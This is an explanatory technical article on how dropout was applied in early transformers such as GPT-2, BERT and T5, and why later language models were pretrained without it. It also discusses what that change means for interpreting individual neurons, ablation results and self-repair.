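# Dropout's disappearance from language model pretraining and what it means for analysing neurons

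## Dropout, neurons and the idea of a privileged basis

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a neural network's activations, its internal values, to zero at every training step. It began as a remedy for overfitting, where a large network fits the quirks of a small training set and then does badly on new data. Early transformer language models such as BERT and GPT-2 were trained with dropout, but later ones such as Chinchilla and Pythia were pretrained (the long first stage of training, on general text) without it.

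Dropout's disappearance from pretraining matters for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal numbers to work out how it produces its output. Researchers often look at what makes a single neuron active, or remove one component and see how much worse the model performs. Dropout has been offered as a possible explanation for why single neurons have meanings and why removing a component does so little damage. If dropout does have these effects, lessons from GPT-2 may not carry over to models trained without it.

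### How dropout works and what it was for

Write hᵢ for one activation in a layer and p for the dropout rate, the probability that a given activation goes to zero. During training the network replaces hᵢ with

h̃ᵢ = mᵢhᵢ / (1 − p), where mᵢ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise.

The mask mᵢ is a weighted coin flip (a Bernoulli variable), drawn independently for each activation and redrawn each time. With p = 0.1, an activation of 1.8 becomes 0 one time in ten and 2.0 the other nine times. Dividing by 1 − p keeps the average at 1.8. At inference, when the trained model is in use, dropout is off and the activation passes through unchanged. This is the convention in *Dropout*, the documentation for PyTorch's widely used implementation, but older papers can differ. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, used p for the probability of *keeping* a unit. They also scaled the weights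 down after training, whereas PyTorch scales the remaining activations up during training. The two procedures are equivalent with suitable learning rates and starting weights.

Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto had introduced the method two years earlier, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), leaving out half of the hidden units on each training case. The purpose was to prevent co-adaptation. In ordinary training, each unit changes in whatever way reduces the error given what all the other units are doing, so one unit can end up correcting the mistakes of another. This may fit the training data very well but fail on new data. If any other unit may be absent at any step, a unit has to be of some use alongside many different combinations of units.

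Srivastava and colleagues compared this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to produce a success than one plot that needs fifty. If each conspirator turns up half the time, the plot of fifty has about one chance in 10¹⁵ of full attendance, while at least one of the ten small plots has it about 27% of the time. They also trained two small image autoencoders (networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it), identical except for dropout. Only the one with dropout had hidden units that looked like detectors of edges and strokes.

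Srivastava and colleagues expected the units in a layer to keep doing different things under dropout. A network could protect itself against dropout by making many copies of each unit, but they thought this a poor solution, for the same reason that simple repetition is a poor way to send a message over a noisy line.

### Neurons and the residual stream

A transformer language model keeps a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. Layers come in two sorts. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's. An MLP layer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately, in the following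 steps:

1. It multiplies the residual-stream vector x by a matrix, which gives a longer vector, typically four times as long.
2. It applies an activation function to each entry of that longer vector on its own. The simplest such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone; GELU, common in language models, is a smoothed relative of it.
3. It multiplies the result by a second matrix, which brings it back to the length of x, and adds it to the stream.

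In symbols, a = GELU(W_in x), and x then becomes x + W_out a. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token.

A *neuron* is one entry of a, read after the activation function. A *residual-stream coordinate* is one entry of x. Both are single numbers in a vector and look similar in code, but only the neuron has been through step 2. Dropout can act on either, and also on the attention probabilities that govern how heads copy information, so it matters a lot which of these GPT-2 applied it to.

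### Why only some spaces have special axes

Suppose a layer writes the vector (2, 0) into a two-coordinate space where every operation is linear, and a later layer reads it with weights (3, 1), which gives 2×3 + 0×1 = 6. Rotating both by 45 degrees changes the vector to about (1.41, 1.41) and the weights to about (1.41, 2.83), but the reading is still 6. The information that was entirely in the first coordinate is now spread equally across both. Since the network behaves the same either way, there's no reason to expect the first coordinate to mean anything in particular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the general argument that applying any invertible matrix M to the representation, and its inverse to the weights that come next, leaves the model identical but changes its coordinates.

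With an elementwise activation function, we can't freely swap one set of axes for another, because the order of rotation and activation affects the result. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

A *privileged basis* is a set of axes that the architecture or training treats differently from a random rotation of them. MLP neurons have one because of the activation function. The architecture doesn't give the residual stream one, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that some of its coordinates do stand out. They tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer, the rule that updates the weights.

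A privileged basis encourages features to line up with the axes but doesn't guarantee that they will. A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction, such as "this text is in French". The model in the 2021 paper had plenty of neurons and an activation function that should have encouraged alignment, but the team found it hard to form hypotheses about most of the neurons. The exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

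### Superposition

A likely cause is *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, three features can share a two-dimensional space if their directions are 120 degrees apart. Projecting the vector onto a feature's direction and applying ReLU gives an estimate of that feature's strength. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the projections are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. When the first two are both active at strength 1, the estimate for each is 0.5 instead of 1. But if each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on 0.25% of inputs, and the occasional error may be acceptable in exchange for representing an extra feature.

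In the 2022 toy models, a network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and approximately reconstructs it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a vector of learned offsets. When there are five features of unequal importance and h has two dimensions, the solution depends on how rare the features are. If the features are always present, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and doesn't represent the rest. If each is absent 80% of the time, it represents the top four as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. A linear network, which lacks the ReLU, never does better by representing more features than it has dimensions, because the interference adds more error than representing the extra feature removes.

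*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the counting rule for the same model. If the model has m dimensions and represents an effective number r of features, the features can all be at right angles as long as r is at most m, but they have to overlap when r is larger.

An MLP layer with more features than neurons can't give each feature its own neuron, however strongly the activation function favours doing so. Some neurons will then respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these *polysemantic*. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, since it only requires more features than dimensions, whether or not the basis is privileged.

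### Removing a part and measuring the loss

To find out what a component does, researchers often *ablate* it by replacing its output with something uninformative and rerunning the model. The replacement may be zero (zero ablation), the component's average output over many inputs (mean ablation), or its output on some other input (resample ablation). The choice matters. If a neuron's output is near 5 on every input, zeroing it removes both the information the neuron carried and a constant that later layers depend on. Mean ablation keeps the constant. Resample ablation keeps the output realistic but can introduce misleading information from the other input.

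Suppose a model is given "The capital of France is" and assigns "Paris" a logit of 10, with 2 of those points coming directly from one attention head's output. Those 2 points are the head's *direct effect*. If everything later in the model stayed fixed, zeroing the head would lower the logit to 8. But later layers take the residual stream as input, so removing the head can change their outputs too. Suppose a later MLP layer now adds 2.5 to the logit instead of 1. The logit ends up at 9.5, so the *total effect* of the ablation, with later layers allowed to change, is a loss of only 0.5. The 1.5-point difference between the direct and total effects is called *self-repair*.

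Mean ablation gives different numbers. If the head adds 1.2 to "Paris" on an average prompt, replacing its output with the mean directly removes only 0.8. A comparison of direct and total effects therefore has to use the same kind of ablation for both. Even then, the results can be odd. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small open model, zeroing an attention head could increase the logit difference, apparently improving the model's performance, even when the head's direct effect was positive.

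### Three claims about dropout

When someone explains a finding about neurons by pointing to dropout, they may mean any of these:

1. Dropout makes the coordinate axes special.
2. Dropout lines features up with the axes.
3. Dropout makes units redundant, so that the model can do without any one of them.

People often confuse these claims about how dropout affects neurons, but they are quite different. For each claim, we need to find out whether it ever held in models trained with dropout, and whether the effect it was meant to explain still appears in models trained without dropout.

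The claim about special axes has the strongest theoretical support. Dropout zeroes coordinates individually, so, like ReLU, it doesn't in general commute with rotation. Srivastava and colleagues showed that in linear regression, dropout on the inputs is exactly equivalent, on average, to adding a penalty of p/(1 − p) × Σ sᵢ²wᵢ² to the squared error, where wᵢ is the weight on input i and sᵢ² is the sum of that input's squared values over the data. Each coordinate has its own term, and rotating the data generally changes the total. For MLP neurons, though, this adds little, because the activation function makes their axes special with or without dropout. The claim matters only in the residual stream. If dropout were the only source of special axes there, then in a model trained without it the coordinates should look no different from random directions, and studying them one by one would be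 pointless.

The claim that features align with the axes is stronger than the claim that the axes are special, and doesn't follow from it. Imagine two features at right angles in a two-coordinate space, with p = 0.5 and only the first feature active, at strength 1. If the features lie along the axes, the first reads 0 half the time and 2 the other half, while the second always correctly reads 0. The mean squared error, summed over both features, is 1. If they lie along the diagonals, the first reads correctly half the time, but whenever it does, the second reads 1 or −1 instead of 0. The total error is again 1. Dropout changes where the errors fall, but squared error is the same for both arrangements. Which one training favours will depend on other factors, such as a ReLU, a different loss or having more features than dimensions. Whether dropout aligns features therefore has to be tested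 by experiment. If it does, single neurons in models trained with dropout should respond to one recognisable thing more often than neurons in otherwise identical models trained without it, and reading GPT-2 neuron by neuron would be safer than doing the same with Pythia.

Redundancy would make neuron-level analysis less reliable, since ablating a neuron would understate what it does. It is also hard to reconcile with features aligning with individual neurons. An efficient way to protect a feature from dropout is to spread it evenly over many neurons. Spreading it over ten cuts the variance that dropout adds to the reading of that feature to a tenth. Losing any one neuron then has little effect on the model, but no single neuron represents the feature. Exact copies would let a feature be both aligned and protected, but they would use neurons that could have done something else, which Srivastava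 and colleagues thought a poor trade. Ablation may also have a small total effect without spreading or copying, if later layers change their output only once something is missing, as in the "Paris" example. Dropout seemed a likely cause of that too, because it removes parts of the network throughout training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports, as a surprise, that such compensation occurs in language models trained without dropout.

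## Where dropout acted in GPT-2

Dropout almost certainly never set MLP neurons to zero during GPT-2's training. It acted on the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens), the attention probabilities, and the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. This rules out the simplest explanation of how dropout might have shaped GPT-2's neurons, but dropout could still have made the coordinates of the model's residual stream special. OpenAI released GPT-2 without its training code, so the evidence comes from the previous model, GPT-1, and from other people's implementations.

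### One training step

The placement is easiest to see in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, part of a widely used library of language models. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks, each made up of an attention layer and an MLP layer, and a residual stream 768 numbers wide. In training, each token goes through these steps:

1. The model looks up one vector for the token and another for its position, and adds them together. Dropout zeroes some of the 768 entries of the sum, which is the start of the residual stream.
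2. In the attention layer, each head scores the current token and all earlier ones, and softmax turns the scores into attention probabilities that add up to 1. Dropout zeroes some of these probabilities. The head uses the others as weights when it copies information from those tokens.
3. An output projection (a matrix) combines the results from all the heads into a vector of 768 numbers. Dropout zeroes some of them, and the model adds the rest to the stream.
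4. The MLP layer expands the stream into 3,072 hidden units, applies GELU and projects the result back down to 768 numbers. Dropout zeroes some of those 768, and the model again adds the rest to the stream.

The model repeats steps 2 to 4 in every block, and each mask scales up the values it doesn't zero. The masks on layer outputs, in steps 3 and 4, are called *residual dropout*.

Residual dropout acts only on what a layer is about to add to the residual stream, so dropping a coordinate leaves intact whatever earlier layers wrote to it. By the end of the smallest GPT-2, each coordinate is a sum of 25 terms, one from the embeddings and 24 from the layers, and each term is dropped or kept independently. This also happens separately for each token, so a layer's output may lose its fifth coordinate at one token and keep it at the next.

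### Evidence from GPT-1 and later code

GPT-1 came out in 2018, a year before GPT-2. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, by Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, lists "residual, embedding, and attention dropouts with a rate of 0.1" among GPT-1's specifications. Hugging Face's version of GPT-1 applies residual dropout after the output projection in both attention and MLP layers, as the GPT-2 code does. Its documentation, *OpenAI GPT*, gives 0.1 as the default for all three rates.

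Radford, Wu and colleagues don't mention dropout when they describe GPT-2 and its training in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They write that GPT-2 largely follows GPT-1 and list changes such as a different position for layer normalisation (a step that rescales the stream before it enters a layer), new starting weights, a larger vocabulary, a longer context and larger batches. Since the GPT-1 paper included dropout in its model specifications and the list has no change to it, the natural reading is that GPT-2 kept dropout at the same rate.

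Some doubt remains because GPT-2 had less need for dropout than GPT-1. GPT-1 trained on about 7,000 books 100 times over, which makes overfitting a real danger. GPT-2 trained on 40 GB of web text, and all four model sizes still underfit it, meaning that they hadn't yet learned all they could from the data. OpenAI could have lowered the dropout rate without reporting it. Sebastian Raschka, who wrote a textbook on building language models, accepts that GPT-2 used dropout but only assumes that it was inherited from the original Transformer. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32c* (Thomas, 2026) quotes the passage.

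The available code doesn't show where dropout acted during GPT-2's training. A copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 code on DagsHub has no dropout in its attention or MLP layers, but that code is for running the finished model, when dropout is off. Hugging Face's version can load OpenAI's weights, so its outputs can be compared with the original's, but they would match wherever Hugging Face had put the dropout, because dropout is off in that comparison too.

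The usual dropout rate of 0.1 for GPT-2 is also inferred from GPT-1, and reimplementations adopted it as a default. For example, *rust-bert 0.5.3* (Docs.rs), a Rust port of Hugging Face's library, uses 0.1 for residual dropout when the user doesn't specify a rate. Because it is a port, its agreement with Hugging Face adds little evidence for the figure.

We can be more confident that the neurons were never masked than that the dropout rate was 0.1, because the neurons would also have been unmasked if OpenAI had turned dropout off for GPT-2. They would have been masked only if OpenAI had added a mask that GPT-1 didn't have and left it out of the list of changes.

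### Masking a layer's output is different from masking its neurons

Leaving out layer normalisation and constant offsets, the MLP layer in Hugging Face's code does this during training:

x → x + D W_out GELU(W_in x)

D is the dropout mask, including its rescaling. Neuron dropout would put the mask one step earlier:

x → x + W_out D GELU(W_in x)

Suppose a layer has two neurons and a two-coordinate output. The first neuron has activation 1 and writes in the direction (3, 1), and the second has activation 2 and writes in the direction (1, 2). Their contributions are (3, 1) and (2, 4), which add up to (5, 5). Ignoring any rescaling, if residual dropout zeroes the first coordinate, the output is (0, 5), and each neuron still contributes to the second coordinate but not the first. If neuron dropout zeroes the first neuron, the output is (2, 4), which is the second neuron's contribution alone.

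In the smallest GPT-2, residual dropout at a rate of 0.1 would remove about 77 of the 768 coordinates from an MLP layer's output at each token. All 3,072 neurons would lose their contributions to those same coordinates and keep their contributions to the rest. Training therefore exposed later layers to missing coordinates in the combined output, but never to the removal of a single neuron while the others stayed intact.

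This matters for the idea that dropout makes neurons redundant. Let y = W_out a be the layer's output before the mask. Residual dropout adds noise to coordinate i with variance

p/(1 − p) × yᵢ²

This variance depends only on the total yᵢ, not on how the neurons divide it. Suppose the total is 1 and p = 0.1. The variance is about 0.11 whether one neuron supplies all of it or ten neurons supply a tenth each. With neuron dropout, the ten neurons would have only a tenth of the single neuron's variance. So neuron dropout, unlike a mask on the layer's output, rewards a network for spreading a feature over many neurons.

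Dropout still affected GPT-2's neurons indirectly. They took their inputs from a noisy residual stream, so their activations would have varied between training steps even on the same text. This may have changed what they learned to respond to. But Hinton's group introduced dropout for a different effect, which depended on individual units being absent. If GPT-2 performs well after a researcher ablates a neuron, the reason can't be that it was trained with neurons missing.

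### Why the mask breaks the symmetry of the residual stream

Dropout could favour individual coordinates of the residual stream, which the rest of the architecture doesn't do. Without dropout, we can rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match, and the model's outputs don't change. Layer normalisation complicates this slightly, because it subtracts the coordinates' average and so treats the direction in which they are all equal differently from the rest. But it doesn't favour any single coordinate, and we can fold its per-coordinate scaling factors into the next layer's weights.

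Now add residual dropout. If a layer's update is u, the original model adds Du to the stream. The rotated model's update is Ru, and since the mask comes after the rotation, it adds DRu. For the two models to remain equivalent under the same mask, this would have to equal RDu, the rotated version of what the original model added. Write Rᵢⱼ for the entry of R in row i and column j, and mᵢ for the coin flip on coordinate i. The corresponding entries of the two products are

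(DR)ᵢⱼ = mᵢRᵢⱼ/(1 − p) and (RD)ᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼmⱼ/(1 − p)

Rotating by R and then applying the dropout mask is a different operation from masking first whenever Rᵢⱼ isn't zero and the mask keeps only one of coordinates i and j. Any rotation that mixes two coordinates therefore fails to commute with some masks.

Training would be unaffected if the noise had the same distribution before and after applying R, even if individual masks gave different results. This is true when R only reorders the coordinates or flips their signs, because every coordinate has the same chance of being dropped. It isn't true of rotations in general. Take the update (2, 0) with p = 0.1. Dropout adds noise with variance 0.44 along the update and none at right angles to it. If we rotate the model by 45 degrees, the update becomes about (1.41, 1.41), and dropout adds noise with variance 0.22 along the update and 0.22 at right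 angles to it. The total variance is the same, but the later layers receive different noise, so the training loss can differ between two models that would be identical without dropout.

Dropout on the embeddings has the same effect, since it also acts on each coordinate of the residual stream separately. So if GPT-2 did use dropout, its training gave the residual stream a privileged basis. The neurons already had one because of GELU.

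### Attention dropout doesn't remove whole heads

Attention dropout doesn't single out coordinates. When a head copies information from a token, it multiplies that token's whole vector (its value vector) by one attention probability. Dropout either removes the vector or scales all of it up by the same factor, so it makes no difference whether we rotate the vector before or after. In symbols, if A_s is the attention probability for token s, v_s its value vector and m_s the coin flip, then

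R Σ m_s A_s v_s = Σ m_s A_s (R v_s)

and the factor 1/(1 − p) passes through in the same way.

Attention dropout also doesn't usually switch off a whole head. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 10*, Thomas works through an example with the words "The fat cat sat on the mat" and a dropout rate of 0.5. In the row for "on", the head starts with probabilities of roughly 0.2 for each of the five words so far. Dropout keeps only those for "fat" and "sat", and doubles them to 0.38 and 0.41. The head still copies from two words instead of five. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, because dropout comes after softmax and nothing normalises them again.

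At a dropout rate of 0.1, a head attending to five tokens would lose all five connections once in 100,000 times. At the first token, though, a head can attend only to that token, so it would lose its entire output one time in ten.

When a head concentrates on one token, attention dropout can remove most of its contribution at a single position. Suppose that, at the end of "The capital of France is", a head gives 95% of its attention to "France". One time in ten, dropout removes that connection, and the head contributes almost none of the information it normally would. Another head that also attends to "France" has its own mask and will usually keep its connection, so a model might benefit from having both. In this way, attention dropout might encourage backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates another head, even though it doesn't drop whole heads.

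Hugging Face's GPT-2 code has a separate setting, `head_mask`, for removing whole heads. It multiplies all of a head's attention probabilities by a number the user chooses, and 0 switches the head off everywhere. The setting is for studying or modifying the model and isn't random. Residual dropout doesn't remove heads either. It acts after the output projection has combined them, so every head's contribution loses the same coordinates, as with neurons.

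### Other early transformers

Vaswani and colleagues introduced the original Transformer, a translation model, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They applied dropout to the embeddings and to the output of each layer, at a rate of 0.1 in the base model and 0.3 in the larger English-to-German model. BERT, which Google released in 2018, used 0.1. Its code also applies dropout to the attention probabilities but, like the GPT-2 reimplementations, not to the MLP hidden units.

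T5, a 2019 Google model, is the exception. Its code applies neuron dropout, using a mask between the activation function and the output projection, and then applies a second mask to the layer's output.

| Model | Dropout rate | Where dropout acted | MLP hidden units masked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Transformer | 0.1 (base); 0.3 (larger English-to-German model) | Embeddings, layer outputs | Not in the paper's description |
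| GPT-1 | 0.1 | Embeddings, attention probabilities, layer outputs | No, in Hugging Face's version |
| BERT | 0.1 | Embeddings, attention probabilities, layer outputs | No |
| GPT-2 | 0.1, inferred from GPT-1 | Same as GPT-1, also inferred | Almost certainly not |
| T5 | 0.1 | Embeddings, attention probabilities, hidden units, layer outputs | Yes |

Of these models, T5 most clearly had to learn to work when individual neurons were dropped. "Trained with dropout" means something different for BERT and GPT-2 than for T5. Turning off BERT's standard dropout tests the effect of noise in its attention and residual stream, not of dropping neurons.

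## How language model pretraining gave up dropout

Between 2019 and 2023, most developers of large language models stopped using dropout in pretraining, mainly because they had more data. GPT-1 went through its books 100 times, but many later models saw most of their training text only about once, so they had little chance to memorise it. The change was never complete. Meta kept dropout in a large model in 2022, and for some well-known models, including Llama, the developers never published a dropout rate.

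### The argument for seeing text once

In *One Epoch Is All You Need*, Komatsuzaki (2019) argued that developers should collect more text and train on it for one epoch (a single pass through the data), without dropout or any other regularization (techniques that reduce overfitting). Training for a single pass was unusual at the time. He listed 40 epochs for BERT and guessed 20 or 100 for GPT-2.

His argument is that fresh text works like a test set. Let θₜ be the model's weights at training step t, and xₜ the text it sees at that step. If the text is new, the weights can't have adapted to it, so the expected loss (prediction error) is the same as on any other text from the same source:

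E[ℓ(θₜ; xₜ)] = L(θₜ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one batch of text and L is the average loss over everything the source could produce. On the first pass through the data, each update follows, on average, the direction that reduces L. On a second pass, the weights already depend on xₜ, so the loss on xₜ can fall because the model has memorised it, even if L is rising. Dropout is used to reduce this gap between the two losses, called overfitting, but a single pass doesn't produce one.

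Komatsuzaki tested this with a 45-million-parameter transformer on sentences from news articles. He trained it for 65,000 steps, either on 45 million tokens ten times over or on 450 million tokens once, each with no dropout and with a dropout rate of 0.1. In the single-pass runs, dropout raised the loss curve, and higher rates raised it more. With repeated text, the best rate seems to have depended on model size, with zero best for an 18-million-parameter model and 0.1 best for a 128-million-parameter model. Rates above 0.1 always did worse.

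The paper's best-known result is that training for one epoch was 1.9 to 3.3 times faster than training for ten. The 45-million-parameter model took 65,000 steps to reach its lowest loss on repeated text and 20,000 to reach the same loss on fresh text without dropout, a ratio of about 3.3. These figures don't isolate the effect of dropout, because the amount of fresh text changed too.

Komatsuzaki also wrote, without giving a source, that GPT-2 used no regularization. This conflicts with the dropout rate of 0.1 usually given for GPT-2 and adds a little to the doubt about that figure.

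### ALBERT and T5 v1.1

Google's ALBERT, a variant of BERT, provided evidence from a larger model the same year. *ALBERT* (2019) reports that the largest versions still hadn't overfitted after a million training steps, so the team removed dropout to give the model more capacity. The model became clearly more accurate at filling in masked words, and its average score on five language tasks rose from 90.4 to 90.7, with small gains on every task.

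The paper claims to be the first to show that dropout can hurt large transformers, but warns that ALBERT is a special case. All its layers share the same weights, so the largest version has only 235 million parameters, compared with 334 million for BERT-large. A model with fewer weights may have less room to memorise its training text, and so may need dropout less.

Google's T5 v1.1 followed in February 2020. Its release notes, reproduced in Hugging Face's *T5v1.1*, describe turning off dropout in pretraining as a "quality win" and recommend turning it back on for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). This change matters for studying neurons because the original T5 was the early transformer that did mask its MLP hidden units, and T5 v1.1 was pretrained without that masking.

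The evidence for the quality win comes from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who was mainly comparing activation functions. One of his models had the same architecture as the original T5 but no dropout in pretraining. It did better on all three sets of tasks:

| Task set | Original T5, with dropout | Shazeer's version, without dropout | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
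| GLUE (language understanding) | 83.28 | 83.80 | 0.24 |
| SuperGLUE (harder language understanding) | 71.36 | 72.76 | 0.42 |
| SQuAD (question answering, exact matches) | 80.88 | 83.18 | 0.34 |

The gains are larger than the usual variation between runs, and Shazeer believed that dropout explained them. But he also fine-tuned one model on a mixture of tasks, whereas the T5 team had fine-tuned a separate model for each, so we can't credit the whole difference to dropout.

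### The large models that followed

Much of the evidence about the largest models of the next few years is second-hand. Xue, Fu and colleagues (2023) write in *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* that GPT-3, PaLM, Chinchilla, Gopher and LLaMA used no dropout, but they cite no source. The claim about Chinchilla has some support from its developer, DeepMind, whose paper *The Hydra Effect* describes a smaller model of the same type as trained without dropout.

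It's harder to be sure whether GPT-3 used dropout. OpenAI described its architecture as GPT-2's with a change to the attention layers. If we infer that GPT-2 inherited dropout from GPT-1, the same reasoning suggests that GPT-3 inherited it from GPT-2. Xue and colleagues may well be right, but OpenAI's description doesn't confirm it.

The evidence is better for GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) and Pythia (2023), open models from the research group EleutherAI. The group released its training configuration files, which set both attention dropout and the dropout on layer outputs to zero. This makes Pythia a good choice for testing whether an effect seen in GPT-2 requires dropout.

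Meta still used dropout when it trained OPT in 2022. It built OPT as an open counterpart to GPT-3, with similar sizes, and the OPT paper reports a dropout rate of 0.1 everywhere except on the embeddings. OPT came out after GPT-NeoX-20B and at about the same time as PaLM and Chinchilla, all of which were trained without dropout. A model's release date is therefore not enough to determine whether it was trained with dropout, and grouping OPT with "modern models without dropout" would put it on the wrong side of a comparison.

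Meta's paper on the original LLaMA doesn't give a dropout rate for pretraining, and neither do its papers on later Llama models. Xue and colleagues nevertheless list the original LLaMA among models that don't use dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) are more careful in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, writing only that LLaMA's developers don't report using it. The code that Meta released for LLaMA contains no dropout, but it is for running the finished model, so, like OpenAI's GPT-2 code, it doesn't show whether dropout was used in training.

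Llama was still probably trained without dropout. The LLaMA paper gives other training settings in detail, including weight decay (a small shrinking of the weights at every step), and by 2023 many developers had stopped using dropout. But researchers draw opposite conclusions from the same omission, assuming a dropout rate of 0.1 for GPT-2 because GPT-1 used dropout, and zero for Llama because many large models before it hadn't.

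The same problem arises with newer models. Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) comes with a configuration file that sets attention dropout to zero, but that file is used to load and run the finished model and isn't a record of how Alibaba trained it.

| Model | Year | Pretraining dropout rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT (largest) | 2019 | 0 in the final version | Stated in the paper |
| T5 v1.1 | 2020 | 0 | Stated in the release notes |
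| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0, with some doubt | Stated in later work |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 0 | Set in the released training configuration |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 0 | Stated in later work |
| PaLM | 2022 | 0 | Stated in later work |
| OPT | 2022 | 0.1, except on embeddings | Stated in the paper |
| Galactica | 2022 | Above 0 | Stated in later work |
| LLaMA | 2023 | Not reported | Not mentioned; later work assumes 0 |
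| Pythia | 2023 | 0 | Set in the released training configuration |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | Not reported | Only a configuration for running the model |

### Why dropout hurts when text is plentiful

The lack of overfitting explains why developers could do without dropout, but not why removing it made their models better. Dropout makes a network learn to cope with noise that won't be there once training ends. Suppose a network reads a feature of strength 1 through a single weight w, and the correct output is also 1. Without dropout, the best weight is 1. With dropout on the feature, the expected squared error is

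(w − 1)² + p/(1 − p) × w²

and the best weight is 1 − p. At a rate of 0.1, training therefore settles on 0.9. When dropout is turned off at the end, the model outputs 0.9 instead of 1.

That caution can help when data are scarce, because a large weight may reflect a chance pattern in the sample. With a steady supply of new text, these patterns average out, so the caution only adds error.

Spreading the feature over ten units raises the output to about 0.99 but takes up capacity the network could have used for other features. This fits the ALBERT team's reason for removing dropout, which was to increase the model's capacity.

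Thomas measured the effect in a small GPT-2-style model in February 2026. Removing dropout cut the loss on test text from 3.692 to 3.641, which means the typical probability of the correct next token rose by about 5%. Another change he tried, limiting the size of the weight updates, cut the loss by 0.014. He ran each version only once, so the exact figures could be partly due to chance. But Liu and colleagues also found that dropout hurt BERT and Pythia models when they retrained them for a single epoch.

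Dropout also takes time, since the computer has to generate and apply a random mask for every affected activation. Thomas's run without dropout took just over three hours, about 15 minutes less than the run with it, though part of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs. If dropping dropout saved even a few per cent on a training run costing millions of dollars, that would be reason enough to drop it when it wasn't improving the model.

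### Repeated text may bring dropout back

The argument for removing dropout depends on a supply of new text, and that supply is limited. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes pretraining as moving towards abundant computing power and limited data. Developers would then have to train on the same text many times. A few passes do little harm, but after that each repeat adds almost nothing, and eventually further training makes the model worse on new text.

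Xue and colleagues ran the clearest test of dropout in both situations. They trained T5 models with the same amount of computation, either on enough text to see it only once or on a small set of about 134 million tokens repeated 256 times. The figures show how often the model correctly predicted missing tokens in text it hadn't trained on:

| Training text | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
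| Enough for a single pass | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| Small set, repeated | 61.7% | 62.9% |

Dropout lowered performance by 0.9 points when text was plentiful and raised it by 1.2 when text was scarce. Dropout is the only difference within each row, so this is much stronger evidence of its effect than a comparison between models such as OPT and Pythia. Dropout recovered less than half of the 2.8 points lost to repetition, so it only partly substitutes for new text.

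Larger models needed more dropout. At 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy still fell late in training with a rate of 0.1, and 0.2 or 0.3 worked best. Xue and colleagues also tried leaving dropout off for the first 16 of the 256 passes before turning it on. This model learned faster at the start than one with dropout throughout and ended up about as good. A developer could therefore reasonably use dropout for only part of pretraining, so a single published rate might not describe the whole run.

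Galactica, Meta's 2022 model for scientific text, may be a real example of dropout preventing overfitting on repeated data. It has 120 billion parameters and trained on 106 billion tokens for four epochs without overfitting. Its developers credited the quality of their data. Xue and colleagues suggest the reason was dropout, because repeating Wikipedia did about as much damage in their tests as repeating ordinary web text. Nobody has retrained Galactica without dropout to check, and four epochs is mild repetition anyway.

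Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, found a larger benefit from dropout in a more modern design. They trained a 600-million-parameter model, based on the smallest Qwen3, on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Without dropout, its loss on new text began to rise after about 28 epochs. With MLP dropout at 0.1, its average score on six tasks went from 46.83 to 51.30. Nearly half of that gain came from one task, predicting the last word of a passage, but the other five also improved.

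This result is important for neurons because Gao and colleagues' MLP dropout masks the neurons themselves, as in the original T5. Dropout on the attention probabilities worked less well, since it stopped the rise in loss but hardly improved the task scores. If developers follow these results, future models could learn to work with some neurons missing, which GPT-2 never had to do.

But they may choose other methods, such as stronger weight decay. Gao and colleagues got an average of 49.95 by raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 and leaving dropout off. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also uses weight decay to protect against repetition, comparing strengths of 0.1 and 1.0 on models of up to a billion parameters.

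In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined dropout with even stronger weight decay. They trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on as little as 100 million tokens, all with a dropout rate of 0.1. For a 257-million-parameter model, raising weight decay from the standard value to 1.6 and retuning the learning rate and number of epochs reduced the loss from 3.88 to 3.42. For the largest model, also training on copies of the text with random tokens masked reduced the loss further, from 3.347 to 3.317.

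All these models had dropout, so the experiment can't show how much dropout helped. It suggests, though, that a rate of 0.1 isn't always enough. Gao and colleagues had 30 times as much text, which may be why the same rate worked so well for them.

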